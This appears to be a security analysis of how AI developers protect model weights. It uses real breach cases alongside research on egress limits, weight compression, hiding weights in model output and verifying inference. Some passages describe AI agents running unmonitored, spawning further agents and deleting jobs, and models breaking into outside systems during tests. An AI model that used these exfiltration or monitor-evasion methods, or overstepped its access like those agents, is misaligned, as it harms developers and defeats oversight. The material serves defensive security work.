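Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. Google discovered those on or about 29 December, about 19 months after the first one, after learning that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at a Beijing investor conference. Google had the logs all along, so it could reconstruct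 what Ding had done once it had a reason to look, whereas OPM could not fully reconstruct what its intruders had done.

The same review found footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be at work. The indictment did not charge the colleague with helping to steal anything, but the favour shows how readily one employee may help another get around a security measure without knowing what the help is for.

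The indictment groups the stolen material into seven categories:

- the internal specifications of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs
- the design and performance of the machines and systems built around TPUs
- the software that manages TPUs
- the design and performance of Google's machines and systems using graphics processors (GPUs), the other main type of AI chip
- the software that manages those processors
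- a custom component for moving data quickly across a network
- the networking software that goes with it

None of the categories contains model weights, though the material could help someone build a data centre for training and running large models. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone, and that his lawyers said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work.

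In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret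 theft*).

The case is therefore poor evidence of what a state can do through an insider. If anything, it suggests that a state could do much better, because a disorganised employee acting for his own benefit went unnoticed for a year and a half. It is also weak evidence about the theft of weights, because Ding's method suited documents that a person can read and copy as text and would not have worked for a file of several terabytes. A limit on large transfers would probably have caught a theft of weights but missed everything Ding took.

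Another recent accusation also concerns information rather than weights. In October 2026 a court kept in custody a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Prosecutors argued for detention by citing the engineer's "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", but this is not evidence that a government was behind the recording.

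### How two-person approval works

Two-person approval is meant to prevent any insider, whether careless or corrupt, from reaching the weights alone. An engineer who needs the file submits a request stating why they need it and for how long. A second authorised person checks the request from their own account. If they agree, the system issues a temporary permission and records both names. The rule is one of the controls on Anthropic's list.

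The system itself has to refuse access until the second person consents. An instruction to ask first would not have physically stopped the British official from making the discs. If the second person approves an hour of general access, the engineer can give a good reason and then do something else. Approving only one specific operation, such as loading a named model onto a named machine, gives the engineer much less freedom, but it is slower and works best when staff rarely need direct access.

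Two-person approval also helps against outsiders, because an intruder who steals one employee's login still needs a second person's approval. If OPM had required it, the intruder with the contractor's password might have had to persuade a real employee to approve a request for background files, and that employee could have noticed something odd.

**Collusion.** The rule fails if both people are working for the thief. Its protection depends heavily on how many people can take part. Suppose 50 employees can request and approve access, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of agreeing to help a foreign state. The chance that at least one would agree is about 39 per cent, and the chance that at least two would is about 9 per cent. With 1,000 employees, both figures exceed 99.9 per cent, so the second approval adds almost nothing. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and a state would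 still have to find the willing people without alerting anyone else. But a developer needs to keep the number of people who can request or approve access small. Colleagues' decisions are also not really independent, since friends on the same team may help each other, as Ding's colleague did with the badge.

**Coercion.** A state can threaten an employee's relatives abroad. Two-person approval makes such threats less useful because the employee also needs a colleague's approval. But the colleague has no grounds to refuse if the employee has a legitimate reason to ask for access, and the state may also be able to threaten the colleague's family. Assigning approvers at random would help, since neither the employee nor the state could choose in advance whom to pressure.

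**Routine approval.** People stop looking closely at requests that are nearly always harmless. Anthropic found this when its staff reviewed commands that an AI coding agent wanted to run. The company judged the review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. Staff may take more care over requests for access to weights, which are rarer and more serious, but the same pressure exists wherever approvers see hundreds of good requests and no bad ones. A developer could test its approvers by occasionally submitting a request that they ought to reject.

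The HMRC case suggests that approval can also fail when the requester and the approver are both honest. The auditors had a legitimate reason to ask for child-benefit data, so a busy manager might well have approved the discs. To prevent this, the manager would have had to ask whether the auditors needed the whole database and how it would travel. Someone approving access to model weights should similarly ask whether the engineer needs the file or could do the work through an interface that never releases it.

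None of this stops a person who can switch the rule off. If a security chief can grant an emergency exception alone, an attacker needs to compromise only that person. Two approvals may also amount to one decision if both approvers report to the same impatient executive. Changes to the approval system therefore need at least as much scrutiny as access to the weights, including review by someone the executive cannot easily dismiss. Sweden had laws that partly served this purpose, but Ågren departed from them anyway, so the reviewer also needs the power to stop a waiver before it takes effect.

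### Are cloud partners' staff "sophisticated insiders"?

Two-person approval at an AI developer does not automatically bind the people who run the developer's rented machines. This led to a public dispute about Anthropic in November 2025. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules under which it develops and protects its models.

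Anthropic promised in its policy that models needing its ASL-3 protections would be well defended against attackers including "corporate espionage teams". It runs its models in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, that company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights and could extract them without too much difficulty. He concluded that Anthropic was probably not protected against attackers it had promised to stop.

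The answer depends partly on who counts as an "insider". On 14 May 2025 Anthropic added an exclusion for "sophisticated insiders", the people with access to systems that process weights. If the term includes executives and technicians at a cloud company, Anthropic's promise doesn't cover theft by them. Habryka called this reading an extreme stretch of the word. He and most of the people he consulted took insiders to be Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that the broad reading could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100.

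Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for partners. He later told Habryka that the May change dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the attack Habryka described was out of scope. He thought it natural to group together everyone with authorised access, including people at partners, and pointed to a definition of insider threats from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve such a theft. He also did not believe that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights.

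Habryka answered that authorisation was irrelevant, because a thief by definition acts without permission, and that the number of people who could reach the machines was what mattered. Karnofsky then narrowed his position, saying he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He counted partner employees who could only reach the machines among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

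Another participant defended the cloud companies' technology. Amazon's Nitro servers, for example, give its staff no mechanism for reading customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist them. He estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year. This figure is a guess, and a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would suffer enormous commercial damage.

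Habryka's argument about the wording is stronger. A reader who sees corporate espionage on the list of threats would not expect the policy to exclude the companies best placed to commit it. Anthropic's broad use of "insider" is common in security, but organisations normally use the term to identify people they need to guard against, whereas this policy uses it to exclude some of those people from its promise. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer language, but Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, the same phrase that had caused the confusion. Outsiders cannot determine whether partner staff could actually extract the weights, because Anthropic does not disclose its arrangements with particular partners.

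The definition matters less for defence against states than the two sides' disagreement suggests. A foreign intelligence service could recruit a technician who services the machines, or get one of its own people hired, without needing a cloud executive's approval. Anthropic also excludes state operations that specifically target it, so it does not promise to stop such a technician under either reading of the definition.

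## Why breaches went unnoticed, and who noticed them

Reports of a breach often give a single figure for how long it lasted, which can obscure three intervals. Dwell time runs from the intruder's first entry until the owner discovers the breach. Containment time runs from discovery until the owner shuts the intruder out. Notice delay runs from discovery until the public learns of the breach. Good monitoring shortens dwell time but does not shorten notice delay, which depends largely on managers' decisions and the law.

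Dwell time matters most for model weights. Shutting an intruder out within an hour of discovery helps a developer little if the intruder copied the complete file a week earlier.

The table covers cases with dates from an official inquiry, a regulator, a court filing or the company's own report.

| Case | Entry to discovery | Discovery to containment | Discovery to public notice | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
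| OPM, intruder X1 | At least 4 months | 68 days | 112 days | A third party, through US-CERT |
| OPM, intruder X2 | 343 days | Unclear | 50 days (personnel records), 85 days | An engineer working for an OPM contractor |
| UK Electoral Commission | 14 months | Less than a month | More than 9 months | The Commission, after suspicious activity on its systems |
| Google, Linwei Ding | 19 months | Unclear | Charges in 2024 | Google, after learning about his start-up |
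| Anthropic, vendors' contractors | Several weeks | 90 minutes | About 4 months | An outside tip |

The entry dates are the least certain. For example, the figure for X2 is measured from the stolen contractor login, although there were earlier traces of intruders at OPM.

In at least two of the five cases, an outsider raised the alarm. Thieves also made some breaches public themselves. A seller advertised the Shanghai police records, and someone put the Philippine voter records online. A state that stole model weights could run the model on its own machines and tell nobody, so a developer cannot count on that kind of warning.

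### The UK Electoral Commission

Intruders had access to the UK Electoral Commission's copies of the electoral registers for 14 months, and the breach affected about 40 million people. The Commission oversees elections and regulates political finance. Its copies held the names and addresses of people who had registered to vote between 2014 and 2022, according to Camden Council's *Electoral Commission data breach* (2023). The fullest public account is *Reprimand*, a formal finding by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator.

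The first known intruder entered on 24 August 2021 through ProxyShell, a chain of three flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail software. Microsoft had released fixes in April and May, so the attack did not require a zero-day. The intruder impersonated a user account and planted web shells, small programs that let someone control a server over the internet. One web shell stayed on the server, and the ICO lists only three later visits to it, in September 2021 and in June and August 2022, so there was little activity to notice.

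A second intruder used the same flaws on 3 October 2021. Their web shell was quarantined, but in March 2022 someone using the same IP address set up a task on a server to download more malicious software. Investigators could not tell whether the intruder had kept their access or broken in again.

On 28 October 2021 an employee reported that the mail server was sending spam. A scan found malware, which the ICO attributes to a third group of activity. The Commission shut down, cleaned and restarted the server, and a new scan showed no infection. The Commission also told the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on such attacks, which strongly recommended that an accredited company investigate the Commission's systems more widely. The Commission thought the incident was isolated, and did only limited work on the old servers because it would soon be moving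 to the cloud.

The first intruder's web shell was still there. The employee reported the spam 65 days after that intruder got in, so a wider investigation might have cut the dwell time from 14 months to just over two. Intruders had access until 27 October 2022, according to the ICO's *The Electoral Commission* (2024). OPM made much the same mistake when it removed the intruder it could see and assumed there was no other. AI developers often replace their computing clusters, and they may also be tempted to neglect one that is about to be retired.

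The Commission identified the breach in October 2022 after suspicious activity on its systems, according to its statement in Cotswold District Council's *Electoral Commission subject to cyber-attack* (2023). It notified the ICO within 72 hours, as the law requires, but did not tell the public until 8 August 2023. The Commission explained, in a statement carried by WiredGov, that it first removed the intruder and improved its security. Some delay was reasonable, because an early announcement can warn an intruder who still has access. But the access had ended by late October, according to the ICO's dates, so removing the intruder explains only a few weeks of the delay.

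In March 2024 the British government attributed the attack to "a China state-affiliated actor". In its reprimand, dated two months later, the ICO still described the intruders as unknown. It also did not specify which of the three groups of activity the government meant, or whether they were connected. Sending spam is more typical of criminals than of spies. If the spammer was a criminal, investigating the spam gave the Commission a chance to find a separate, stealthier intruder, but the clean-up falsely reassured it.

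Auditors also quickly cracked the passwords of 178 active accounts, because users had kept the password the service desk gave them or chosen a similar one. They found eight more known server flaws that the intruders had not used. The Commission has since required multi-factor login for all users, and UKAuthority's *Electoral Commission hit by cyber attack* reported that the Commission had improved its monitoring and alerts.

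### Why intruders stay unseen

**Missing logs.** OPM could not reconstruct the early part of its breach because it had kept too few logs. Newer organisations can lose theirs through a single setting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant for internal use turned off the bioweapon filters for all of these conversations and stopped the system from logging what the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had access during that time. Anthropic still had the conversations themselves, and when it searched them afterwards it found no clearly concerning misuse. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

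Without logs, an owner may notice only activity that causes damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security writer's commentary, describes an AI agent that ran unmonitored on a cluster with very sensitive resources. It started more unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted many other jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A thief copying a file would not have drawn attention this way.

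Defenders can spot a theft in their logs only if they know what normal activity looks like. When the mass theft of background files began, OPM had only a few months of traffic records for comparison, and at least one intruder had been on its network for part of that time. A baseline recorded during an intrusion can make the intruder's activity look normal. Unusual activity is also harder to spot at research companies, because their staff routinely start new experiments and move large files. Monitoring is easier if the weights are kept in an area where only a few kinds of activity take place.

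Intruders are hard to notice when they look like valid users. The KeyPoint login at OPM, the impersonated account at the Electoral Commission and Ding's own account at Google all belonged to authorized users. Defenders can make alarms more sensitive, but then staff have to sort through more false alarms.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reported that a second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases discarded most of the true ones. Staff then review about 50 episodes a week. Anthropic sampled some of the agents' less common activity at a rate of 0.2 per cent. If the system picks requests at random, the chance that at least one is checked is about 18 per cent for an episode of 100 requests and about 86 per cent for an episode of 1,000.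 This system is designed to detect misbehaving models rather than human intruders, but the same trade-off applies to both.

Decoys can reduce false alarms. Nobody has an ordinary reason to open a decoy file, so almost any attempt deserves investigation. In October 2024, Anthropic included fake model weights among its planned security measures (Anthropic, 2026). A decoy works less well against an insider who knows which file is real, and it does not detect someone who copies weights from the memory of a machine running the model.

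**An organisation cannot monitor a system it has forgotten.** OPM's auditors found that the agency had no accurate inventory of its servers. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its previous risk report had not counted the platforms used by its vendors as a source of risk. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, attacksurfaceai recommends that developers list every model they use internally, including versions without safeguards and versions trained to misbehave for research. The list would also need to include the location of each copy of the weights, since a half-forgotten copy probably has weaker monitoring.

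Records help uncover a breach only when someone searches the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan missed some transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for the evaluator METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. None of the four incidents involved stolen weights, but the January one went unnoticed for about seven months even though Anthropic had a transcript of it.

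### Why watching a known intruder can backfire

OPM watched X1 for 68 days before evicting it. During that time, X1 copied documents about the agency's most sensitive systems, and X2 gained a foothold.

An intruder who controls a mail server may be able to read the staff's messages about the investigation, including the date of the planned eviction. They can then install another backdoor or finish copying before that date. Defenders therefore need a way to communicate outside the compromised network.

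Evicting an intruder immediately carries the opposite risk. The Electoral Commission cleaned its server promptly but did not find out who else was in it. Cleaning a machine can also destroy evidence that investigators need, unless someone copies its memory and disks first.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by cutting off access to the real weights before it starts watching an intruder. It could suspend the accounts that can decrypt them and leave a decoy within the intruder's reach. It should also decide in advance what would make it end the operation, because staff who are learning a lot from the intruder may be reluctant to stop. These steps protect the weights only if the developer has found every route to them, so it still has to search for other intruders.

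Defenders may also have very little time to detect an intrusion. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached sales, personnel and IT information, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that nobody had reached the weights. Anthropic did much better than OPM, though researchers who report what they find are an easier test than a state trying to stay hidden.

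### OpenAI's messaging system, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. This account comes from two people familiar with the incident, cited in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

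Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did. The article gives no date for the entry or the discovery, so the dwell and containment times are unknown.

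The company may have been right about the hacker, but it made that judgement without help from law enforcement. Governments can compare an intruder's methods and infrastructure with those in other attacks, including attacks that remain secret. OPM learned from outsiders that data was leaving its network, and the NCSC saw similarities between other attacks and an incident the Electoral Commission had considered isolated. A developer that keeps a breach secret gives up this kind of help.

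Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, wrote to its board after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the dismissal was politically motivated. The company said his security concerns had not led to it and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

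The intrusion shows that a thief could learn valuable things without reaching OpenAI's weights, but it is not evidence that anyone could have stolen the weights in 2023. Staff also use chat to share system names, addresses and sometimes passwords, so an intruder can use a messaging system as a guide, much as the stolen manuals could be used at OPM. If the hacker really never reached the systems holding the models, the separation between those systems and the messaging system may have worked, or the hacker may not have tried to cross it.

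### Contractors and Anthropic's models, 2026

In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic told the company that people were misusing its models. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities.

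The route was open for several weeks. For about two of them, Mythos Preview was reachable through it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It said nobody had taken weights or customer data, or breached its core networks.

Journalists had reported something similar in April. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, quoted Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". VKTR relayed Bloomberg's account that a group had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, by guessing the model's location and using the access of a contractor's employee. The month, the model and the contractor connection match Anthropic's August account,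 but guessing a location differs from exploiting a flaw to get a key. The published accounts do not establish that they describe the same incident. If they do, the public learned of it within weeks rather than after four months.

The 90-minute containment shows that Anthropic could act quickly once it knew where to look, but not how soon it would have noticed without the tip. Two weeks of access is more than 200 times as long, and a thief copying weights might need only part of that time, depending on how fast data could leave the network.

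An API key, like a customer's account, gives no access to the weights file, so the incident does not show that the contractors could have reached the weights. It also means the contractors did not test the stronger controls around the weights, such as two-person approval. Those controls may be monitored much better than the vendors' platform was, but the incident does not show that either.

Thezvi considered distillation by far the most worrying possible use of the key. According to rud.is, Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the copying model's abilities. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks would take about 700 requests a day, which a simple script could send unless the key had a strict limit. Neither commentary reports that the contractors used the key this way.

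## Getting the data out: bulk copying and permitted queries

How much an intruder can take before anyone notices depends on the size of the data and how fast the intruder can copy it out. Suppose a register holds 2 kilobytes of text on each of 50 million people, or 100 gigabytes in all. A model with a trillion weights, stored compactly at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The table shows how long each would take to copy over a fast connection and a slow one.

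| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of the register | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| The whole register | 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| The whole model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

To save the data, the owner has to detect the copying and stop it before it finishes:

detection time + containment time < size ÷ speed

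Detection time here is measured from the start of copying. If a one-terabyte model is copied at 1 gigabit per second, an owner who needs 90 minutes to contain a theft, as Anthropic did with its contractors, has about 43 minutes to notice it. At 1 megabit per second, the same owner has about three months. Even that would not have been enough at OPM, where the second intruder went unnoticed for 343 days. To make the copy take that long, the owner would have to limit the transfer rate to about 0.27 megabits per second.

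Stealing a terabyte of data is no longer unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who abused its models, describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers. In another break-in, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

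### What one per cent is worth

One per cent of the register is half a million complete records. The same report describes an operation, which Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, that broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. At 2 kilobytes each, the records would take up 600 megabytes, which a thief could copy in five seconds on the fast connection and 80 minutes on the slow one.

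A thief who copies one per cent of a trillion-parameter language model's weights gets ten billion numbers but can't use them to answer a question. The model passes each request through a long series of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, so it doesn't work with only a few of them.

Stealing a small amount of data can still be useful if the target is an add-on to a model. Companies often adapt a model to a task by training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, that works alongside the original ones. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, an early 2026 post about research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, puts the size of a LoRA at 10 to 200 megabytes. If the original model is public and only the LoRA is secret, a thief needs to copy no more data than is in part of a government register.

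### Egress limits

Limiting egress bandwidth slows copying, which helps most when the thief needs the whole file. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around its weights.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which Ryan Greenblatt first posted in February 2024, explains why the size of weights makes such limits attractive. A company could route all data leaving its inference machines through a few cables and cap the total. If separate equipment enforced the cap, even an intruder who controlled all of those machines could not exceed it. Counting the data on a cable is also much simpler than securing all the software on a server. Engineers could build several independent counters, some from unusual hardware, so that one backdoor would not defeat them all.

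The cap must be high enough for the model's responses to reach customers. Greenblatt expected that the text a company's best model generated over its lifetime would be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model's weights, and perhaps about the same size. He reasoned that if a model was going to generate far more text than it had seen in training, the company would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Much of the text a model handles is customers' input, which doesn't need to leave the data centre.

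Greenblatt gave the idea about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could extract the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. He said that he was not a security expert and that whether it would work depended on usage figures only the companies have.

Later estimates of customer traffic suggest that a limit on outgoing data would not delay a thief for long. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* guesses that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit just high enough to serve customers would then delay a thief by about a day. The guess is rough because it scales up the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A reader using other figures estimated 1 to 10 terabytes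 of text per data centre per day and models of 1 to 10 terabytes, and the post's author largely agreed. A company can lower the limit at each site by spreading its customers over several data centres, but this helps only if the intruder has not reached them all.

A company can tighten the limit further by compressing its answers. It places copies of a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, inside and outside the protected network. The weaker model predicts each word of the answer, so the protected machines need to send only enough data to correct its predictions. For ordinary chatbot conversations, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* reports that this lengthens the one-day delay to 5 days, or 10 if the company adapts the weaker model to each subject. For mathematics and coding questions, asking the strong model to shorten its answers lengthens the delay to 20 days, but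 customers then receive a reworded answer.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested a more extreme method. The weaker model attempts a problem, sends the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises its answer. Only ten bits per problem have to leave the protected network, and a service that ran entirely this way could delay a thief for about 250 days. But the method closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones, so no company could yet rely on it.

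### Where egress limits fail

An egress limit does not stop people from carrying data out of the building. A portable drive can hold a terabyte, so a thief with physical access could remove in one evening what would take 93 days to send over the slow connection. Greenblatt suggested building a data centre with a single entrance, searching everyone who leaves, and having maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He conceded that searches might miss storage devices that contain no metal.

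An intruder who controls the inference machines can also use the model without copying its weights, for example to write malware or analyse stolen documents. Only the answers need to leave the machines. Greenblatt thought this less harmful than losing the weights but still capable of causing huge problems. The owner can at least stop this use by evicting the intruder.

Customer demand also varies, so a limit set for the busiest hour leaves spare capacity at three in the morning that a thief could use without slowing anyone's service. A thief who did not mind being noticed could displace the customers' traffic altogether. The company would soon see its service fail, but it would have to respond before the copying finished, and the limit determines how long that takes.

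Limits may help even if a state seizes a data centre by force. In a reply to readers, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* suggests combining a limit with enclosures that destroy the chips when someone opens them, and describes this as its most speculative point. The attackers would have the machines but could not get the weights out quickly, which would give the owner's government some time to retake the site.

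For identity databases, egress limits mainly reduce the size of the loss. At 1 megabit per second, OPM's intruders would have needed weeks to copy files that might otherwise have taken hours, but they could have started with the most valuable officials' records.

### A smaller file to steal

Thieves can also compress model weights to get them out faster. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that they could make models 16 to 100 times smaller than the usual two bytes per parameter with little loss of ability. Companies that compress models for everyday use stop at about four times because the result still has to run quickly. A thief can accept a file that needs some repair after the theft, and the repair costs far less than training a new model. They estimate that this compression could cut the time needed to get a model out from months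 to days.

The trillion-weight model would shrink to between 20 and 125 gigabytes, about the size of the register. Brown and colleagues assume the defender has the same chance of detecting the theft on each day of copying. If that chance is *p* and copying takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies their formula to a connection of 1 megabit per second, on the assumption that the defender stops the theft as soon as they detect it.

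| File | Copying time | Thief succeeds if daily detection chance is 1% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 93 days | 39% | 1% |
| 125 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 12 days | 89% | 55% |
| 20 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | 2 days | 98% | 91% |

A defender with a 5 per cent daily chance of detecting the theft would almost always save the one-terabyte file but would usually lose the 125-gigabyte one. Thieves who compress the file also cancel much of what defenders gain by compressing their customers' text. Suppose a company shrinks that text tenfold and lowers its limit on outgoing data from a terabyte a day to 100 gigabytes. The one-terabyte file would take ten days to leave, but the 125-gigabyte version would take only 30 hours.

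The evidence is better for 16-fold compression than for 100-fold. Brown and colleagues ran their main test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent at roughly 16-fold compression. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about tenfold compression, though the researchers did much less to repair it. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent. The highest compression figures come from a model with 70 billion weights, but the researchers measured only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, not what the model could still do. They found signs that larger models compress better, which would be bad for frontier companies if it holds at a trillion weights.

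The type of output a service sends to customers affects how long theft takes at least as much as compression does. Brown and colleagues estimated how long a thief would need to steal a model about the size of GPT-4 by hiding its weights in the service's normal output. If the thief controlled the largest share of traffic they considered, stealing the uncompressed model through text alone would take about 16 years. It would take about four months if the average user also received one image a day. Compressing the weights 32-fold would cut the text-only time to about six months and the time with images to about four days. A company could therefore protect its weights better by generating images and video on separate machines, so that the machines holding its best language model send out only text.

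Brown and colleagues also tested some defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, also fell short because a thief can partly undo this. A hidden mark recording where and when the company made each copy worked better, and survived further training. However, they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark, and it can only help to trace a copy after it has been stolen.

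### Checking that a server's answers are genuine

An inference server has to send answers to customers, so a thief who controls one may try to hide the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

Their method relies on how a language model chooses its words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using a random number. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should therefore get almost exactly the same answer.

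The company records each question, answer and seed in a log. A separate, well-protected server picks some of these exchanges at random and calculates which tokens the model should have chosen. If the answer contains tokens that the model was very unlikely to produce, the security team investigates. Checking takes less computing time than answering, because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to write a new one token by token.

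The two calculations do not always agree, because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, this allowed a different choice at about 2 per cent of tokens. A thief can hide data in those choices without looking suspicious, but there are few of them.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 questions from real chatbot conversations. They calculated that, for the largest model, a thief who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity. If a service sent enough text to carry out a one-terabyte model in a day, the theft would therefore take more than 200 days.

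These figures are upper bounds under the experiment's conditions, so a real thief might get less data out. But a thief might also find questions that leave the model more room for choice than ordinary conversations do, a possibility the researchers leave for future work. The paper also reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. A million checks could therefore produce nearly 10,000 false alarms or about 100, and a security team could investigate only the smaller number.

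The guarantee also assumes that nobody steals the hardware or reads secrets from its timing or power use, that the checking server is uncompromised, and that nobody can alter the log. Every outgoing message must answer a logged question, and the thief must be unable to predict which answers the company will check. These are reasonable aims for a well-defended company, but a state with years to prepare would attack the checking server and the log as well.

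The company needs an egress limit as well as checking, because a thief who doesn't mind being detected can ignore the checks and send the weights as fast as the connection allows. The limit gives the company time to react. Compression weakens checking too. If the one-terabyte model were compressed to an eighth of its size, it would take about 25 days to leave under the 200-fold slowdown. The Electoral Commission and OPM both took far longer than that to find their intruders.

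### Buying lookups in India's Aadhaar system

Someone with permission to query a system can take data out without copying it in bulk. India's Aadhaar programme, which covers more than a billion people, gives residents a 12-digit identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. In January 2018 *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, reported that one of its journalists had paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees, about $8, for a login to an official-looking website. When the journalist typed in an Aadhaar number, the site displayed the holder's name, address, photograph, phone number and email address. For another 300 rupees, the seller provided software for printing Aadhaar cards.

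The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the programme, denied any breach. It said that someone appeared to have misused a search tool meant for officials who help residents with their records, that the fingerprints and iris scans were safe, and that it could trace the misuse through its logs. It also filed a police complaint that named the reporter.

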